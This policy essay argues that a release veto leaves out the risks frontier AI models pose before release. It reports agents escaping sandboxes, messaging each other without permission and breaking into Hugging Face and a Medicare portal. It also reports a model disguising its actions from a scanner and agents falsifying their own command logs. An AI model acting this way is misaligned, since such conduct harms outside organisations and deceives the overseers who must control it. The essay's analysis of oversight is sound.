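# Frontier AI risks before market release and the oversight a release veto leaves out

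## What a release veto controls and what it leaves out

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, like the ones behind ChatGPT. One common proposal, borrowed from medicine, would require the developer to test the model and a public regulator to decide from the results whether it may go on sale. This would give the regulator a release veto, the power to refuse a model's release to customers or the public. But before release, the developer trains the model for months, stores it, and may use it inside the company, and in each of these phases the model can cause harm that a release decision comes too late to prevent. Some models never reach customers, so their pre-release period, which starts with training, never ends.

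In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

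OpenAI made this decision itself, but a regulator's refusal would also have kept the model from customers. In either case, the developer still has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can train them further or use the model in-house. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after resuming training of its most capable systems with their internet access cut off. It is unclear from the article whether OpenAI built 6.2 from the weights of 6.1, but withholding 6.1 from release would not have prevented that.

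### Approval regulation and its conditions

At a 2023 congressional hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would involve. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Neither a barrier to entry alone nor testing without a veto meets this definition. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required developers to report certain test results but did not require approval based on them.

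Under this definition, the veto can apply at any stage of development, not only at sale. Drug regulation has a gate before sale. Carpenter and Ezell note that every drug under study in the United States must hold the status of an Investigational New Drug. The FDA therefore knows about a molecule long before anybody applies to market it. An AI regime with a release veto and no earlier gate would provide less oversight than the drug regime it imitates.

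Carpenter and Ezell also ask what conditions an industry must meet for approval regulation to work. They draw these conditions from medicines and compare them with frontier AI as it stood in 2024.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An identifiable product | A molecule, which the law defines | Further training or added software can change what a model does, so it is unclear when a new product begins |
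| Identifiable firms | Patents and costly trials make developers known | The originators are mostly known; the many firms that adapt or deploy models are harder to oversee |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and established statistics | Nobody can list all the harms, let alone put probabilities on them |
| Observable testing | The regulator sees trials on roughly the firm's own schedule | Developers hold the models and document their tests unevenly |
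| Observable development | Insurers, clinics and drug enforcement make hidden products hard to sell | Data-centre operators may notice a very large training run; many small developers would be harder to watch |
| Enforceability | An agency can punish a firm for selling an unapproved drug | Developers may leave work unreported or do it abroad |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforceability and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. They do not think these obstacles are permanent, and they point out that drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. Before release, observable development looks like the hardest condition to meet. A firm has to put a drug in front of doctors, insurers and patients to profit from it, but it can profit from a model by using it internally, without involving outsiders.

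### The life of a model

Developers start by planning how large the model should be, what data it will learn from, and how much computing power to spend. At this point, a thief could steal only the plan and the methods behind it.

Pre-training comes next. The model predicts what follows at each point in an enormous body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. It is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a press figure best taken as an order of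 magnitude. Suppose each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months. The total would be 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁷ FLOP. Lawmakers often use training compute as a trigger for legal duties because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, although it is only a rough proxy for danger.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model now often runs code and uses tools in an environment the developer has set up, so it starts to matter how well the developer has sealed it.

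Around this stage developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A "helpful-only" version lacks this training and tries to do whatever anyone asks. Developers have good reason to make such versions, because testers can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the task.

The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a usable model that staff can test, use or train further. The model a regulator examines is therefore one of a series, and helpful-only versions of it may be stored on the same servers.

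Testing can begin on early checkpoints and continues on the release candidate. By then, the capability that worries a regulator already exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, broke out of the sandbox that is supposed to contain web pages, and ran commands on the host computer. Internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it, needs no customer or launch date and may begin during this testing.

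Release comes last and can also happen in steps. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers within days. These customers send requests to a model that runs on computers the developer controls. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

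A release veto applies only at this last stage. The regulator can demand tests of the candidate and refuse it, but the developer decides everything earlier unless another rule covers it. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model met that threshold. A model at this level, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened targets and work out attacks that use them, with nobody directing it along the way. For at least three and a half weeks, the company held a model that it suspected had this capability, and there was no release for a regulator to refuse. OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements,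 but it did so under its own policy, which calls for stronger safeguards at this level during development as well as before release.

### What the veto does well

Checking models just before release makes sense for a large class of harms, because release increases the number of potential users from a few thousand to millions. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, criticises safety policies built around pre-release testing. But it calls such testing probably necessary, because it can prevent many harms by outsiders, such as cybercrime committed through a company's online service or the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

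A regulator can also ask for particular test results before release. OpenAI ran one set of tests in which prompts try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. With a veto, a regulator could have such tests repeated and hold the release until the results were good enough.

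GPT-6.1 Astra shows the same benefit. OpenAI was expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, where it would have handled more complex tasks with less human help. Withholding the model avoided exposing all the users of those products at once to its tendency to exceed its authority and misreport its actions, whatever happened to the weights afterwards.

A release veto matters most when the release can't be undone. In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed an open-weight model to allow more safety testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the company could not take the weights back once they were out, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*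 (2025). A company can switch off a model that runs on computers it controls, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. For open-weight models, a veto may be the last chance anyone has to prevent misuse by the public.

### The drug on the shelf

A veto at the point of release works tolerably well for medicines, partly because an unapproved drug mostly goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell observe that regulators and the public see less of the products that never reach the market, but that this matters little because there is not much risk that somebody will seize them and put them to other uses. A thief who wanted to hurt many people with a stolen compound would have to manufacture it and then get people to take it.

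Model weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Each copy works as well as the original, and anyone who has one and enough chips can run the model. Carpenter and Ezell see little besides intellectual property law and cybersecurity to prevent outsiders from using a model unsafely, whether they steal the weights or build a similar model. The developer can also get a great deal of work out of the model without selling it, which is hardly true of a drug.

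A model that passes every test as a product can still be dangerous if its weights are stolen, because a regulator usually approves the weights together with the protections around them. OpenAI describes three layers of protection against cyber misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen what passes through the system, and later detection of abusive accounts. Only the refusals are in the weights, so a thief avoids the other two layers and can weaken the refusals with further training. If the stolen checkpoint is a helpful-only version, it has no refusals to begin with.

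A closer comparison is with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result. METR wants the same for developers of models that could help build advanced bioweapons or automate AI research. Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval should extend to a large training run, some kinds of modification after pre-training, or the operation of a large data centre that trains and stores regulated models.

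### Three routes to harm before release

METR describes three ways a model can harm the public without being released. The first is theft, in which an outsider steals the weights and misuses the model, or steals the developer's algorithmic secrets and trains their own model. Testing how the model treats paying customers offers almost no protection against this.

Insiders are the second route. Employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and a few people could secretly decide how to use it. Testing after internal use has begun is too late. Ordinary safeguards may not help much either, since a helpful-only version of the model would not refuse an employee's requests.

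The third route doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A model working as an agent on long tasks with little supervision may pursue goals its developer did not intend. METR suggests that such an agent could sabotage AI research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it, and that some of this could happen during training.

METR argued from what such systems could do, and in January 2025 a reader could fairly have called the third route speculative. By September 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI was treating that route as a practical problem. The company wrote that a model with advanced cyber capabilities could cause harm without a malicious user, in internal development as much as in external deployment. This is better evidence than an outside critic's warning because OpenAI was admitting a risk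 in its own product.

The three routes differ in how reversible they are. METR points out that taking a model off a public service ends misuse by customers, and that stopping internal use ends the risks from that use. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because someone could still steal the existing weights even if nobody trains or runs the model again.

A stop order, a binding instruction to halt a training run or a use of a model, can do a lot against insiders and against a misbehaving agent, provided it arrives before the agent has copied itself elsewhere. It does very little against theft. Strong security for as long as the weights exist helps protect against theft, as does deleting every copy, including old checkpoints and helpful-only versions, but neither can recover a copy that has already been stolen. If OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, it has to guard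 them as carefully as those of any model it sells.

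## What incidents before release have shown

The best-documented case of 2026 happened in July, when agents running on a model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running code and using tools. These agents were taking a test of cyber skills, of the sort an approval regime would require, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack another company.

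### From a training run to Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. In May and June the company ran reinforcement learning on several research models, including one it calls Internal Model 1. In many of the training environments, agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May an agent nonetheless left a note for other agents in a shared service. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet, and by 26 June agents had administrator rights over the shared service.

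Training may have strengthened these habits. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced Internal Model 1 and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during the run. It also found that training had rewarded some of the cheating.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages and some of their internet access. The people who handled the security response in July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it failed. The security team repaired it, incidentally erasing the agents' messages, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging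 Face breach* (2026).

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which the benchmark's makers had not noticed. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

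METR found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI at first described the attack as a search for test solutions, but METR concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to METR, the agents could already produce the flags but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

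Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, but took part anyway. One held off running unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Others saw what the group was doing and refused to join.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company detected the intrusion with its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and connected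 the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI's precautions before the incident are in dispute. In a letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) accused the company of failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and that the agents combined flaws nobody knew about. Both accounts can be true, because checking for known flaws can't establish that a system will contain a model that is especially good at finding unknown ones. OpenAI's own staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, which is harder for the company to explain.

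### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Researchers normally use the portal for aggregated data. During an internal evaluation, the model was looking for figures on public spending on medicines, and the portal refused some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

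The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government has found evidence that it reached patient records. The model also wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the model's dealings with three other government sites ultimately appeared to be normal use of public information, although press reports sometimes describe several government websites as breached.

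The delay caused more anger than the intrusion. OpenAI learnt of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, by writing to a publicly listed email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That was 84 days after the intrusion on 18 June. Depending on when in August OpenAI found out, it was unaware for 44 to 74 of those days and knew without telling the government for the remaining 10 to 40.

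Better monitoring of evaluations might have shortened the first part of the delay. OpenAI could have shortened the second just by sending the email sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learnt to notify people even when its information was incomplete.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case. By then the intrusion into Australia's own portal was 36 days old, and OpenAI had not yet discovered it.

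### A result posted to GitHub

A milder case involved a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods, and which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In an internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules ask entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to prevent outside access, and then published the result.

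OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) compares this with earlier models, which gave up on posting when they met the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record entries, including one by an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating, cite the model's method.

In a separate task, the same model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from the server that graded it. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user that it was trying to get past the scanner. OpenAI stopped internal use of the model, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole work sessions, and then restored limited access.

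The harm was minor, and limited internal use exposed the problem while few people depended on the model, as intended. But OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed this behaviour. They were suited to models that worked for shorter periods, and many of the model's individual steps looked acceptable until someone considered where they were leading.

### Other developers and a further training run

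Other developers have had such cases too. Anthropic has disclosed that its models breached three organisations. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, was running the tests in two more cases, one involving a Google model and the other a Meta model. In the Google case, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cyber test in May 2026, according to a brief secondhand mention in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. These cases make it hard to blame the problem on one company's carelessness, and they suggest that having outside specialists run the tests does not remove the risk.

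Another incident occurred in an OpenAI training run on 20 September, two months after the company had linked its agents to Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of the runs contained at least one. This rate is useful because incident disclosures almost never include how often nothing went wrong.

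### Whether a release veto would have prevented them

OpenAI's four best-documented cases differ most in how long it took for people outside the company to find out.

| Case | Stage | Already released? | Who noticed | Days until outsiders were told | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet, from 12 May | Training | No | OpenAI staff, in late May | 86, until OpenAI described it at a conference on 6 August | Failure of an internal service |
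| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Evaluation | Main model no; GPT-5.6 Sol yes | Hugging Face | 9 or 10 until OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already found the intrusion | Exposure of internal data and credentials |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Evaluation | No | OpenAI, in a review in August | 84, until OpenAI told the government | Access to non-public statistics and file names; files written to a server |
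| GitHub post | Evaluation, during a period of limited internal use | No | OpenAI | At least 70, until public disclosure | Publication of a private result |

A release veto would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI (2026) first called the main model a "pre-release" model, but a week later the company said it was a research prototype never intended for the public. OpenAI would have had no reason to submit it for approval, so a regulator that acted only on applications would not have known about it.

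GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Blocking Sol's launch would not have stopped OpenAI from running the same test. The version tested also differed from the product, because OpenAI had reduced its tendency to refuse cyber requests and left out the usual classifiers.

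After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. If that result holds, a regulator could test the product as customers receive it, find almost nothing wrong, and approve it, while the same weights remained far more dangerous in the developer's own test environment. OpenAI designed the test itself, so outsiders should repeat it before anyone relies on the size of the drop.

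The Medicare case also happened before there was a release for a regulator to refuse. A regulator could in principle have later rejected the model because of it. But OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until August, so for at least six weeks it could not have disclosed it even in an honest application.

Requiring a regulator's permission before internal use, as well as before sale, might not have prevented the GitHub incident. If the regulator had relied on OpenAI's existing evaluations, it would probably have approved the model, because those evaluations missed the problem. Only monitoring the model in use revealed it. A stricter regime would therefore also have needed continued monitoring after approval and the power to suspend permission.

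A veto also could not have prevented the two training incidents or the cases in Irregular's tests. A regulator that refuses a model because of a test result has to let somebody run the test first, and by then the test may already have caused the harm.

### Testing as a source of risk

The incidents involving Hugging Face, Medicare and the GitHub post all began in evaluations. This is a problem for anyone designing an approval regime, because such a regime would require more evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

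Part of the risk comes from testing the limits of a model's abilities. To find out the most a model can do in a cyberattack, a tester removes its refusals and gives it difficult targets, tools and plenty of computing time. In the Hugging Face case, the agents that used unusually large amounts of reasoning did most of the damage. A regulator that wanted to know the upper limit of a model's abilities would need tests run under roughly these conditions.

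The physical risks of a medical trial fall mainly on people who have agreed to take part, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, comparing the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers.

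This is not a reason for regulators to ask for fewer tests. Without tests, a developer might sell a model with these abilities and learn about them only after customers had used them to harm people. Much of the danger also came from test conditions that weren't needed to measure the model's abilities. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in many of its training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in. A monitor that alerts a person does not make the model less able to find a flaw, so OpenAI could have removed the refusals and kept the monitoring.

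OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim probably overstates the monitors' ability, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from this incident to make them better at spotting this behaviour. It is still hard to see a good reason for running a test designed to bring out attacks without such monitoring.

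The quality of the test also mattered, because faulty questions set off much of the agents' search for ways to cheat. The agents had an impossible task, a great deal of computing time, and little training in when to give up. A regulator that prescribes a benchmark takes on some responsibility for removing impossible tasks and giving the model an acceptable way to stop. It would also need to specify where a developer may run the test, who must watch, and who can end it. A rule that only required developers to test for dangerous cyber capabilities could make them repeat the most dangerous part of what OpenAI did.

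### How far the evidence goes

All these cases became public between July and October 2026, mostly because a developer chose to disclose them or an outsider found them. According to a legal researcher cited by Transformer, even the Hugging Face break-in might not have met the threshold for mandatory reporting under state AI laws. Nobody can tell from the disclosures how many similar cases remain unknown. Most of the detailed accounts involve OpenAI, possibly because its controls were worse than its rivals', but it has also searched its records harder since July. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, so it may find older cases.

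The wiki incident illustrates how incomplete a company's first account can be. In early September, after Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a communally edited German site, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Within days, outside researchers had found more than ten other websites that the agents had used in the same way. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) adds that this behaviour did not amount to hacking. The harm was slight, but outsiders had now twice shown that the agents' activity was more extensive than previously known.

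Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to OpenAI that the campaign was more sprawling than the company had first disclosed. Representative Casar's office complained that the company had failed to release the logs members of Congress had requested.

METR's independent inquiry into the Hugging Face case is the best check on OpenAI's account, but it was narrow. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they assessed, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record of their own commands.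 METR saw this only on a small scale, but it means that even complete logs may not be fully accurate.

The cases are also weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. In ExploitGym, a model's task is to break into software, and OpenAI had weakened the safeguards that normally restrain it. The 700 agents that joined the attack were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 comes from a particular set of runs and can't be applied to a company's everyday use of a model. The Medicare and GitHub cases are more worrying in this respect, because looking up health spending and improving a training method are ordinary tasks that don't require breaking into anything.

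None of these incidents caused mass harm. No injuries have been reported, and the known losses are exposed data and credentials, interrupted services and repair costs. But the incidents do show that unreleased models can get past their developers' barriers and into other organisations' systems without anyone directing them to. A catastrophe is still a forecast, and whether one happens depends on how much more capable the models become and whether developers' controls improve as quickly.

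## The case for regulating only at release, and the replies

Someone could accept OpenAI's and METR's accounts of all these incidents and still want the law to apply only at release. The damage so far has been small, whereas rules on research would immediately take time and money.

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft for the US House of Representatives, draws a version of this line. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but would let them keep regulating what happens after deployment. Development here means training, fine-tuning and the developer's own decision about whether a model is safe enough to deploy, so a state release veto would probably break the rule too. AI Central's *Free to Build* describes a similar preference in a White House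 order of the same month, which asks developers for voluntary early access to their models but doesn't limit how they build them.

But the draft's line applies only to the states. Its federal rules would require large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use and how they protect their model weights, and would require developers to report serious incidents. Its sponsors evidently thought some regulation should apply before release, so the release-only view goes further than they do.

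### More users, more risk

Release gives a model far more users, some of them malicious. If every user had the same small chance of causing harm, the total risk would rise in proportion to their number. A regulator with a limited staff would then do the most good by focusing on release. The company also chooses the employees who use a model before release, and it can monitor and dismiss them.

This is a good argument about misuse by customers. It is weaker for a model that misbehaves by itself, because the chance of harm per use can be much higher inside the company. OpenAI measured a hundredfold difference between its test environment and ChatGPT's ordinary set-up. Nobody has shown that this difference holds for other work, but if it did, 10,000 runs in a bare research environment would carry as much risk as a million runs by customers. OpenAI launched more than 10,000 agents in the July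 evaluation alone.

The number of users hardly matters for theft, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) therefore wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

### Who pays for an accident

A developer whose model misbehaves before release usually suffers for it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release among OpenAI's recent setbacks, and estimates that they lost the company weeks to months of work. A company that could lose that much work has a strong reason to improve its containment, and it knows its own systems better than any inspector.

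OpenAI did tighten its controls after July. But the same incentive existed in May, when its staff noticed agents reaching the internet, and it wasn't enough to prevent what followed. Some of the harm also fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, and Parrack notes that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company that delays a test to improve containment bears the burden of the delay, but part of the benefit goes to organisations it has never dealt with.

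The usual remedy for this is liability. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, developers would have to count other people's losses as their own, and no official would need to approve research in advance. Much of the necessary law already exists. Computer-crime and negligence law apply inside companies, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the draft would leave general laws and common-law remedies in place.

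Whether this could replace regulation depends on how much of the harm a developer would pay for. Suppose an accident has probability *p* and causes a loss *L*. Victims identify the developer and win in court with probability *q*, and the developer has assets and insurance worth *A*. Society's expected loss is *p* × *L*, but the developer's expected bill is only *p* × *q* × min(*L*, *A*), because it can't pay more than it has.

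If a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and a claim against it has even odds of succeeding, the expected harm is $100 million but the developer's expected payout is only $5 million. A $20 million precaution that removed the danger entirely would save society five times what it cost, but the developer would lose money by taking it.

The draft's thresholds show how large the gap between *L* and *A* can be. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, but a company with just over $50 million in yearly revenue can qualify as a frontier developer. Damage of $1 billion would equal about twenty years of that company's revenue. The richest developers could pay that amount, but perhaps not the damages from a pandemic, and compensation does little for people who have died.

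The probability of a successful claim, *q*, may also be low. Hugging Face did not know at first whose model had attacked it, and Australia's government went weeks without knowing of any intrusion. People harmed by a stolen model might never learn where it came from. Criminal law has a different weakness. The main US computer-crime offences require somebody to act knowingly or intentionally, and that requirement is hard to apply to a company whose agent broke in without instructions.

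Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that legal development could still create serious risks to national security. He also doubts that the "uncertain prospect" of a lawsuit would keep auditors honest when the companies they audit are paying them. Under the draft, that prospect would hardly deter them, because licensed auditors would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury.

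Liability is still useful, and incident reporting would make it work better by raising *q*. But the draft would send those reports to the government in confidence, so someone would still have to tell the victims.

### Whether officials can judge research

A finished product is easier for a regulator to examine than ongoing research, which keeps changing and often has results that the researchers themselves can't predict. An official asked to approve a training run would have to guess at the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. If the official guessed cautiously, useful research would be delayed, and the public would not know what it had lost.

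The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes vetting at release. It expects a vetting agency to end up serving the industry it regulates or punishing companies the government dislikes. It thinks retaliation is especially likely with AI because models can produce expressive content. Its main evidence is the treatment of Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from the model. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the model down for everyone, and it had to negotiate privately to get the restriction lifted. Cato complains that nobody knows what made Fable too dangerous to release or what would have made it safe enough.

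The Fable case is a serious warning against giving officials a vague power over research. They could abuse it before a model has customers who would notice. Cato still asks Congress for a statute, limited to significant risks and with checks on the regulator. It thinks even an FDA-style process would bring published reasons, technical grounds and a right of appeal, all of which the White House's improvised approach lacked.

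The argument that officials lack the skill to regulate research is probably also an argument against a release veto, since a regulator that can't interpret a developer's tests during training won't be able to interpret them on release day.

Part of that ignorance comes from a lack of access to information. Fist, Khan and colleagues observe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside the companies. Bullock adds that a government can't build technical expertise in days or even months, so it has to start before an emergency. He is not confident that it would do the job well. The Commerce Department would run the draft's regime, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

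Some duties require little scientific judgement. An official does not need to understand reinforcement learning to ask whether somebody has copied the weights, or whether a company reported a break-in on time. The draft's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also exempt most university research.

Fist and colleagues suggest a sensible boundary between oversight and science. They want the law to require companies to disclose how they manage risks and what incidents they have had, but would leave publication of the underlying science voluntary. They would accept a rule only if it aims at serious and irreversible harm, has little downside if the danger turns out not to be real, does not slow the spread of existing AI, does not put cautious developers at a disadvantage and does not create an agency that is easy to misuse. A duty to report stolen weights would meet these conditions fairly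 easily, but licensing every large experiment would not easily meet several of them.

The free-speech objection is also strongest against rules that let officials decide what a public model may say. A rule about who can copy a model's weights does not give them that power.

### China

MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warning that Americans might "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". She was objecting to fifty different sets of state rules, but people use the same argument against national rules. The strength of the argument depends on how large the American lead is and how much a rule would shrink it.

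ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The first figure relies on Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a common capability index and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

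The second figure comes mostly from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work. It estimated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on the past relation between compute and capability, it calculated that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch AI observed. ChinaTalk instead adds the recovered months to the observed gap, which gives about 13.5 months.

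The two routes agree, but both depend on the same estimate of distillation, for which the evidence is scarce. The institute based that estimate partly on experiments that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Chinese labs can learn from American ones in other ways too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, researchers changing jobs and reconstruction from public information, and notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. Any of these other kinds of copying could produce the steady lag of a few months that America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* takes as a sign of distillation.

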